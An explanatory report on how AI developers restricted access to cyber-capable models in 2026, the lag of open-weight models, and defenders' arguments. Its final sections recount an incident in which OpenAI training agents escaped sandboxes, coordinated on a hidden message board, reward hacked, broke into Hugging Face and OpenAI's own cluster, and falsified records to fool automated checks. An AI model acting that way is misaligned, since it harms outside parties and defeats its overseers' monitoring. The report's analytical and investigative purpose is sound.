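Anthropic says preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It therefore keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. The case for releasing Fable 5 depends on both how rarely the safeguards fail and how quickly Anthropic detects a failure, and the published tests mostly measure how rarely they fail.

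### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The reasoning was that repairing a flaw in an operating system or browser protects everyone who uses it, so a few dozen well-chosen organisations could protect far more people than their own staff.

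On 9 June 2026 Anthropic split its next model into two versions. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, was for the Glasswing partners. When a user asks Fable 5 for something related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, separate AI systems called classifiers detect the request and pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. The user is told about the switch. The hacking classifiers cover reconnaissance and movement through a network as well as exploits, because the model is good at all of them.

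By then Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic consults the US government about expanding access further.

In August Anthropic also began letting customers of its Claude Security product have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, and it probably is. But attackers can also use a list of unrepaired flaws, so somebody still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code.

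OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a more permissive version for authorised work such as staging attacks on a client's network. OpenAI had trained the permissive version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable. Defenders at the second level still could not use the model to steal login details, deploy malware or break into other people's systems.

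By late November 2026, OpenAI's programme was called Daybreak and had two levels of approval. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangements, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them.

| Access | Who can get it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The general public | The full model, with safeguards that block or limit risky work |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted | The same model with fewer safeguards |
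| OpenAI standard access | The general public | OpenAI's main models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | A specialised cyber model with fewer refusals |

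### What honest users lose

Much security work looks the same whether an attacker or a defender does it. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of a published flaw to check that a repair has worked. The ordinary version refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions, while a verified defender gets the demonstration. An equally honest user who isn't verified has to write it unaided or apply for approval.

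Anthropic admits that its classifiers catch harmless requests, and says that they trigger in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That average covers all users, including people who use the model for spreadsheets and legal documents. A security researcher might trigger the classifiers several times a day without changing the average much. The false alarms mostly affect people doing security work, which restriction is supposed to help.

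Restrictions affect independent researchers most, because they cannot apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI makes some exceptions. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. Approved organisations may test other parties' systems with permission, but they may not build Daybreak into products for their customers. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule was a problem for organisations that don't let suppliers keep their data. The company has since let eligible customers who already had an exemption keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2, and is developing monitoring that runs on data stored in the customer's own systems.

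These costs are worth paying if restriction keeps the models away from attackers. There are several ways it could fail to.

### Leaks, jailbreaks and rival companies

Restriction failed in a small way with Mythos Preview. According to Bloomberg News, several unauthorised people gained access to the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. A few reportedly belonged to a private online chat group, and a data breach at another company had helped them.

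The leak is embarrassing for a scheme meant to control access, and it suggests that a spy agency could have got in too. But it let only a handful of people use the model, far fewer than a general release would. Because the model is hosted, the developer can close their accounts once it finds them and can study what they did, whereas a thief who copied the weights would be far harder to stop.

Rivals can also end a company's lead. UK AISI counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its partners. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release did not give attackers everything Anthropic was withholding, but those safeguards were now all that kept the public from comparable abilities.

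A developer's own cheaper models also catch up with its restricted ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-step attack exercises. By November, Opus 5.5, from the tier below Mythos, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. To keep that level of skill away from unvetted users altogether, a company would have to restrict access to more and more of its products. In practice, Anthropic relies on safeguards for all but the newest capabilities.

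### How far open-weight models are behind

The most serious test of restriction is how soon an open-weight model can do the same things as the restricted models, because the safeguards on closed models then no longer matter much. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would soon publish the weights, which it later did, according to TechInformed. A week after the initial release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models.

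The testers used two kinds of exercise. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It awards credit for each stage of building an exploit, up to full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

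| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the cyber range | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete intrusions on the cyber range | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 earned all of its credit in the benchmark's earlier stages. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks.

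Supporters of restriction can reasonably point out that in July, open-weight models still could not develop exploits, the step that Glasswing was mainly meant to keep from attackers. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, might explain the weakness. If so, classifiers that keep exploit work out of a closed model's answers may also slow the progress of models trained on them.

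The complete intrusion is more worrying, because the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do against well-protected companies. One success in ten attempts is also too small a sample for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what those models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. That is the right comparison for measuring the lag, but it understates how useful Kimi K3 is to criminals relative to the closed models, because they can use its full ability without having to bypass safeguards.

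Current estimates put open-weight models about four to seven months behind closed ones. UK AISI found that on short exercises, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On AISI's cyber ranges, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index from the research group Epoch AI and puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. Every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models completed their first exercises in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by the summer.

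The next open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of the June Mythos model. Moonshot released it in October and its weights in November. On 8 December 2026, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new and better-defended cyber ranges. Neither model finished the hardest range. On another, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the intrusion in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to the institute's figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That network had real-time antivirus and patched machines, so it was a fairer test than the July one. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

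The difference between three and two is too small to rank the models, but UK AISI judged them comparable on all three ranges and thought the gap had "broadly held". Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So a model with similar ability on this kind of task became available for anyone to download about seven months after Glasswing began. The new results do not cover exploit writing, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind, so defenders may have more time there.

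### What a delay gains

If defenders get a capable model before attackers get a similar one, attackers will not be able to use the flaws that defenders fix in the meantime. The benefit of the delay is roughly its length in months multiplied by the number of flaws defenders fix each month.

Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws, about as many as Anthropic said its first partners had found by May. The repair rates below are invented to show how much depends on them.

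| Flaws repaired each month | Repaired in 4 months | Repaired in 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 (0.8%) | 140 (1.4%) |
| 200 | 800 (8%) | 1,400 (14%) |
| 1,000 | 4,000 (40%) | 7,000 (70%) |

Researchers' estimates of the lag differ by less than a factor of two. The repair rate could vary much more. The security researcher Patrick Garrity estimates that under 1% of the flaws found had been fixed by September, which would put the rate near the top row. On those figures, seven months of restriction gained very little. Adding a hundred engineers to write patches might do more good than another month of delay.

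Even these numbers overstate the benefit, because defenders would have found and repaired some of the flaws anyway, and a patch protects nobody until users install it. Publishing a patch can even help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. On the other hand, some flaws matter far more than others. If the first hundred repairs are in operating systems and browsers, they may prevent more harm than the next thousand.

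The simple multiplication also leaves out what would have happened if the developer had released the model to everyone. More defenders would have had it, so they would have repaired flaws faster, but every attacker would have had it too. Suppose the chosen partners repair 500 flaws a month, all defenders together would repair 750, and the lag is five months. The unit of exposure is the flaw-month, which is one flaw left open for one month while attackers have the model.

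With immediate release, defenders take about 13.3 months to repair all 10,000 flaws. The number of unrepaired flaws falls steadily from 10,000 to zero, averaging 5,000, so the total exposure is about 66,700 flaw-months.

With restriction, the partners repair 2,500 flaws before attackers get a similar model. Defenders then need ten months to repair the other 7,500, so total exposure is 37,500 flaw-months, 44% less than without restriction.

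Suppose some attackers have the model from the start, because of a leak, a jailbreak or a capable government. An average of 8,750 flaws are open during the five months of restriction. If every attacker had the model, that would add 43,750 flaw-months, and restriction would do more harm than good. If attackers with only a tenth of total attacking capacity had it, that would add about 4,400, and restriction would still do much more good than harm. Restriction breaks even when attackers with the model account for two-thirds of attacking capacity, which is the partners' repair rate divided by everybody's (500 ÷ 750).

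That ratio gives the break-even point for any lag that ends before the partners run out of flaws to repair. A longer lag increases a restriction's benefit or harm but doesn't turn one into the other. If the partners could manage only 75 repairs a month while all defenders together could manage 750, restriction would backfire once a tenth of attacking capacity had the model. The choice of partners therefore matters a great deal. So does the kind of attacker who gets access, because one intelligence service may count for more than a thousand petty criminals. This calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous and assumes that nobody writes new ones, so it is more useful for finding what to measure than for deciding how long to hold a model back.

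### What would settle the dispute

The repair rate is the most important missing number. Anthropic could publish monthly counts of the flaws its partners had confirmed, the flaws they had patched, and the patches installed on most users' machines. It gave roughly 50 organisations access to the model in April and about 150 more in June, so researchers could compare how quickly the two groups repaired their software in the weeks when only the April group had the model. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose the most important software makers first, and they probably already had better security teams.

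Testers could also check whether the repairs fixed flaws that attackers could now find. They could give Kimi K3.1 Pro versions of the software from before the Glasswing repairs and see how many of the repaired flaws it finds without help. If it finds most of them, the delay kept attackers from exploiting flaws they could now discover themselves. If it finds hardly any, the partners were repairing flaws that attackers with open-weight models still could not find, and the benefit lies further in the future.

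The most useful evidence about the lag would be the date on which an open-weight model first achieves full code execution on about 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Developers would need to report how many unauthorised users and successful jailbreaks they detect, how long each one lasts, and how often their classifiers block legitimate security work. Frequent jailbreaks and frequent blocking of defenders would together be a strong argument for wider access, even if open-weight models stayed seven months behind.

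## The case for ordinary security measures and wide access

Many people who defend networks for a living think the argument over who should get the strongest models distracts from the routine, unfinished work of putting ordinary security measures in place. In their view, AI makes known attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change how to stop them. Some also think people are safer when capable models are widely available. The two views support each other, but a person can hold only one of them. New Zealand's official guidance, for example, recommends ordinary security measures and takes no position on who should have the models.

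### Known attacks at higher speed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies got onto the open internet and into other people's systems. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, took these incidents seriously but objected, in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), to the leap from an AI that can hack everything to one that controls everything and then kills everyone. Guerrero-Saade said that businesses and the maintainers of open-source software should be hardening their systems, and that people were instead using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments".

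Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told CyberScoop that companies can monitor what their agents do, limit their permissions and watch for odd behaviour. He acknowledged that this reduces capability and speed somewhat, but called it a familiar trade-off. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's NCSC, criticised a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. Martin called it "not a credible warning" because it didn't explain how the agents would break in, keep control of the machines or escape the police.

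These experts were mostly answering fears about AI acting on its own. Governments apply the same reasoning to criminals who use AI. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two British ministers wrote to the country's business leaders. *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) cited the AI Security Institute's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The ministers told businesses to take "the same cyber hygiene measures" as before. They advised boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and companies to earn Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. They wrote that most successful attacks exploit outdated software, weak passwords or missing backups.

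The advice can stay the same while the models improve because an intruder has to complete several steps, and each measure blocks or slows one of them. Patching removes known flaws. Access control, which includes multi-factor authentication and giving each account only the permissions it needs, makes a stolen password less useful. Network separation keeps an intruder on one machine from reaching the rest, and monitoring checks for unusual behaviour. The British Library's attackers began moving through its network within three minutes. An AI agent might need only seconds, but it would still need a working login and a route to the next machine.

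By late November 2026 the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but still thought that good practice could prevent nearly all of them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". This strongly supports the practitioners, but the agency can only judge attacks that somebody noticed, and it described the current AI tools as noisy and easy to detect. Its sample is less likely to include a quiet intrusion through an unknown flaw.

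### Unpatched systems and unknown flaws

Security agencies have given this advice for years, and many organisations still don't follow it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. The British Library's partial use of multi-factor authentication is one example. Practitioners argue that this is a reason to fund and require the basics, and that withholding a model from the public doesn't fix vulnerable servers. Britain offers free cyber insurance to small organisations that earn the certificate, and ministers have a bill before Parliament to strengthen protections for critical services.

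The reply is right about what would work, but it doesn't show that enough organisations will act in time. Researchers could test this by measuring what share of organisations patch a serious flaw within a week and whether that share is rising. Organisations have less and less time to act, because an AI agent can find a forgotten key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Flaws that nobody knows about are a harder problem. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that zero-days may be difficult to prevent and detect, and tells organisations to assume that somebody will break in. Some ordinary measures help much more than others in that case.

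| Measure | What it does against a zero-day |
|---|---|
| Patching | Nothing until the software's maker releases a patch |
| Taking systems off the public internet | Stops an outsider from reaching the flaw directly |
| Access control | Limits what an intruder can do, unless the flaw bypasses the check itself |
| Network separation | Confines the intruder, unless the flaw is in the equipment that separates the network |
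| Monitoring | May reveal what the intruder does after breaking in |
| Backups and a rehearsed recovery plan | Shorten the outage |

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argues in Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that patching faster is not enough, and that organisations also need to expose less to the internet and design their systems better.

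A test result published on 1 December 2026 gave more reason to doubt the practitioners' view. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, although the testers had planted no flaw in it. One model broke in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet, to patch within hours, and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

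Only the speed is new in that advice. But the claim that organisations need the same measures, much faster, is weaker than the claim that the same measures are enough. An organisation that takes a month to test and install a patch would have to change its staffing, its suppliers and perhaps its software to do it in a few hours.

### Joshua Saxe's case for wide access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) goes further and argues that restricting models makes people less safe. Saxe starts from the premise that attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws, which attackers then exploit and defenders fix. The outcome therefore depends on who adopts the model, how, and how fast. Few supporters of restriction would dispute that, so the argument depends on Saxe's further premises, nearly all of which are empirical.

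**Defenders surely outnumber attackers** by head count, and they have far more of the chips that run AI. But they can't yet use AI as freely, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in a post reported by Alexander Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker whose agent crashes a victim's server loses very little, whereas a hospital that lets an agent change its network could cut off its own wards. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), an Estonian group of officials, industry specialists and academics, also see the numbers differently. They write in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* that most nations are "the smaller force" because they face more attacks than they have the capacity to handle.

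Saxe replies that defenders have strong reason to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing, while skilled, well-funded teams have less to gain because they can already break into any organisation. Saxe does not account for unskilled attackers, who may gain the most.

**Defenders can check software before they release it.** Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, and for years they have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, and they became core defensive tools, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing than attackers did. The comparison is partial because a fuzzer typically reports a crash and a person must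 then work out how to exploit it, while the best models can now find the flaw and work out the exploit.

Checking new software also does nothing for the software already in use. According to Techdirt, Microsoft's engineers used Mythos Preview in April 2026 to find 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, and couldn't patch them as fast as the model found them. Saxe could answer that the bugs already existed and that Microsoft was better off knowing about them. But the engineers were hurrying to finish by 31 May, when they expected the rest of the world to catch up, so they were using the kind of head start that restricting access is supposed to provide.

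**Defenders lose the most from restrictions.** When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed a protest letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". The signatories know the work, but the restrictions also inconvenience them. Supporters of restriction can offer trusted access as a remedy, though Stamos's side can reply that some independent researchers and small firms don't qualify. Developers could measure how many honest users a restriction turns away and what those users would have fixed.

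**Attackers prefer models that nobody monitors.** The NCSC's account partly supports this claim, since it attributes the low cost of recent attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". But the resellers' customers are paying for hosted models, which is evidence against the claim. So are the extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic investigated in 2025, in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic caught both, however, which fits Saxe's proposal to make closed models widely available "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response".

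Providers cannot monitor a model that someone has downloaded. Saxe accepts this and argues that if attackers can turn to open-weight models that are only months behind closed ones, withholding the closed ones mostly handicaps defenders. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* quotes Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, as saying that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. This offers some support for Saxe's argument, though reproducing the discoveries is easier than making them, because the researchers could know roughly where to look.

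Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, and this is the least well-supported step. Saxe admits that it could give attackers more capability "in the shadows", beyond the monitoring that was supposed to make wide access safe. Saxe argues that Chinese open-weight models may otherwise end up running commands on servers throughout the democracies, and that this danger "dramatically outweighs" the help to attackers, but gives no estimate of either risk. The comparison depends on how likely it is that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a published model undetected, and on whether users could guard against it by limiting what the model may do.

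### Building AI agents that attack

If attackers will have capable agents whatever developers do, defenders may need attacking agents of their own. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) begins with the shortage of skilled attackers that has protected small targets. An agent doesn't have to be an expert to end that protection. If an attempt costs $5 and a success brings in $5,000 (invented figures), the attacker profits if more than one attempt in a thousand works.

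Supporters of wide access expect the safeguards on models to fail, even when attackers can't download the weights. Even if a developer removes exploit code from the training data, the model can still reason its way to an attack. Filters on a model's answers can miss a harmful task that an attacker has split into harmless-looking steps.

They conclude from this that defenders need to know which flaws attackers are likely to exploit. An ordinary list of flaws doesn't include that information, but an AI agent can provide it by trying the attacks in a safe copy of the system.

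Zhuo and colleagues make three proposals. Researchers should build tests that cover a whole attack, because existing tests left out steps such as chaining several exploits together. Developers should move from agents that follow a procedure written by experts to agents that learn by practice on cyber ranges, where it is easy to check whether an attack worked and reward the agent. Organisations should keep these agents inside isolated, audited ranges, log everything the agents do, and use the results to train separate agents for public release that only detect and repair flaws.

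Zhuo and colleagues agree with Saxe that safeguards won't stop a determined attacker, but they would tightly restrict the strongest hacking agents. Their plan depends on separating attack from repair, which may be difficult because an agent that can explain and patch a flaw also reveals to its user where the flaw is.

They also answer the objection that criminals will avoid unreliable agents, pointing out that early phishing kits were unreliable too and still made money. They concede that training expert hacking agents is hard, because good data on real attacks are scarce and agents handle specialist security tools badly. In February 2026 they described training agents to find zero-days as "underexplored". Two months later Anthropic announced that a general-purpose model was finding them in large numbers, so defenders may not need specially trained agents.

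Containment has turned out to be the more pressing problem. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Hartman's answer applies here too. Permissions and monitoring are known ways to contain an agent, and developers need to use them.

### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the broadest argument of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available, but they think how quickly AI has effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They want a range of defences centred on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which they call "the most neglected component today".

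In the earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so it could fail after one discovery that makes capable models much cheaper to train. Better defenses for hospitals and power grids remain useful no matter who attacks or with what tools. Raieste and colleagues add that a country should decide in advance which services must not fail, and aim to make attacks "nondecisive" rather than impossible. The British Library might have recovered in days or weeks instead of months if it had kept spare machines ready for its backups.

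Kapoor and Narayanan's theory that organisations change slowly invites an objection, because defenders would then adopt new protections slowly while a criminal could start using a new model the same day. They accept that attackers avoid this delay. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and admit that the US government is bad at the coordination that resilience requires. They reply that governments should pay for AI-assisted security testing in places that can't afford it, and extend bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, well beyond technology companies. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also say that resilience would be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, but don't estimate the cost of either.

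Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. This standard is not purely empirical. Two people could agree on how fast hospitals patch and which models criminals use, and still disagree about whether a company should have to withhold a useful tool because strangers might misuse it.

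## The case that hacking skill makes misaligned AI more dangerous

The arguments about access mostly concern how outsiders might misuse a model, but many people in AI safety also worry that a model might do harm nobody asked for. They single out hacking because developers rely on computer security to keep their models under control.

### Why control depends on computer security

Developers don't fully trust the models they train, so they limit what a model can access. During testing, an agent usually works in a sandbox, a virtual computer with little or no connection to other systems. The agent's account has few permissions, and other software records the agent's actions. If the agent pursues something its developer didn't intend, these precautions should keep the damage small.

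Nearly all of these limits depend on software, so a model that is good at finding software flaws can get past limits that would stop a weaker model with the same aim. An agent that cheats on a test is a nuisance to its developer, but if it can break into other companies to cheat, it endangers them too. On this argument, the same misalignment can do more harm in a model that is better at hacking, whether or not learning to hack makes a model misaligned. A test of hacking ability is therefore also a rough measure of how much harm a model could do if it were misaligned.

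This concern predates AI models that can hack. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed hacking among the few abilities that would matter most in a very advanced AI, partly because a confined system could use it to escape and then take over other people's computers. Both were writing about hypothetical machines, and critics could fairly say that nobody had seen one behave this way.

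A developer could avoid much of the problem by running a model on computers with no outside connection. But agents need software, data and sometimes the web to do useful work, and each connection gives a model with hacking skills something to attack.

### The warnings before July 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the trouble began two months earlier. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach, a task OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to get onto the internet by breaking into one of the few services available to it. It failed but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note on the same service asking for it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their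 own, turning the service into a message board.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with help from the notes | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
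| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which erased the board |
| 8 July | Set up a new board and regained internet access | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests the day before, and did not detect the new activity until 19 July |

The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the flaw they had found and let the tests resume. The isolation then failed again because the sandboxes could still reach a shared internal service with other flaws that nobody knew about.

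### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some of them for days. It had switched off the classifiers that block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

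Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

Two non-profits that study risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research, sent three researchers to OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the new board. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat.

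Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include.

The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and several coordinators recruited agents for risky experiments, choosing ones that had little computing budget left. Some of the recruits ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest.

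Agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold details of the scorer or records of earlier test runs. On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day agents broke into the company's production systems through previously unknown flaws, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join. About 700 took part in all. Early on 12 July many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators never learned why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July.

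OpenAI still didn't know that its own models were responsible. By then agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day led staff to investigate. They found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced it the next day.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, obtained company credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied a small amount of private test data into a public dataset. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's working software. They broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at a third company, which OpenAI has not named. OpenAI says its own customers'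 data were unaffected. The damage was limited for such a deep intrusion, and a criminal gang with the same access could have done far more.

### What OpenAI and the outside investigators found

OpenAI described the behaviour as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot". It blamed four habits: persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, adopting other agents' goals, and reward hacking, which means scoring well by a method the task's designers did not intend. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. Similar probing became more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the research model.

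OpenAI also blamed its lack of safeguards. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

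The outside investigators found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another carried on after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway. A few agents declined to take part. On the board that agents used to coordinate the break-in, one asked whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

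The investigators had another AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The interest in credentials and infrastructure looks like the behaviour Omohundro predicted, since such access is useful for many purposes. But the classification was rough, and the hacking exercise the agents had been set may have made them more likely to look for access.

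Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. But agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Almost all their efforts to hide what they had done were aimed at automated checks.

The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, always in small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports are hard to reconcile on this point, and the discrepancy needs to be resolved because monitoring depends on accurate records.

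### Limits of the outside inquiry

OpenAI decided what the three researchers could study. They had six days on its premises, worked from seven agreed questions, and could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the origins of the message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the research model.

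The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they noted every important removal. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also say that some of their wording and redactions reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in.

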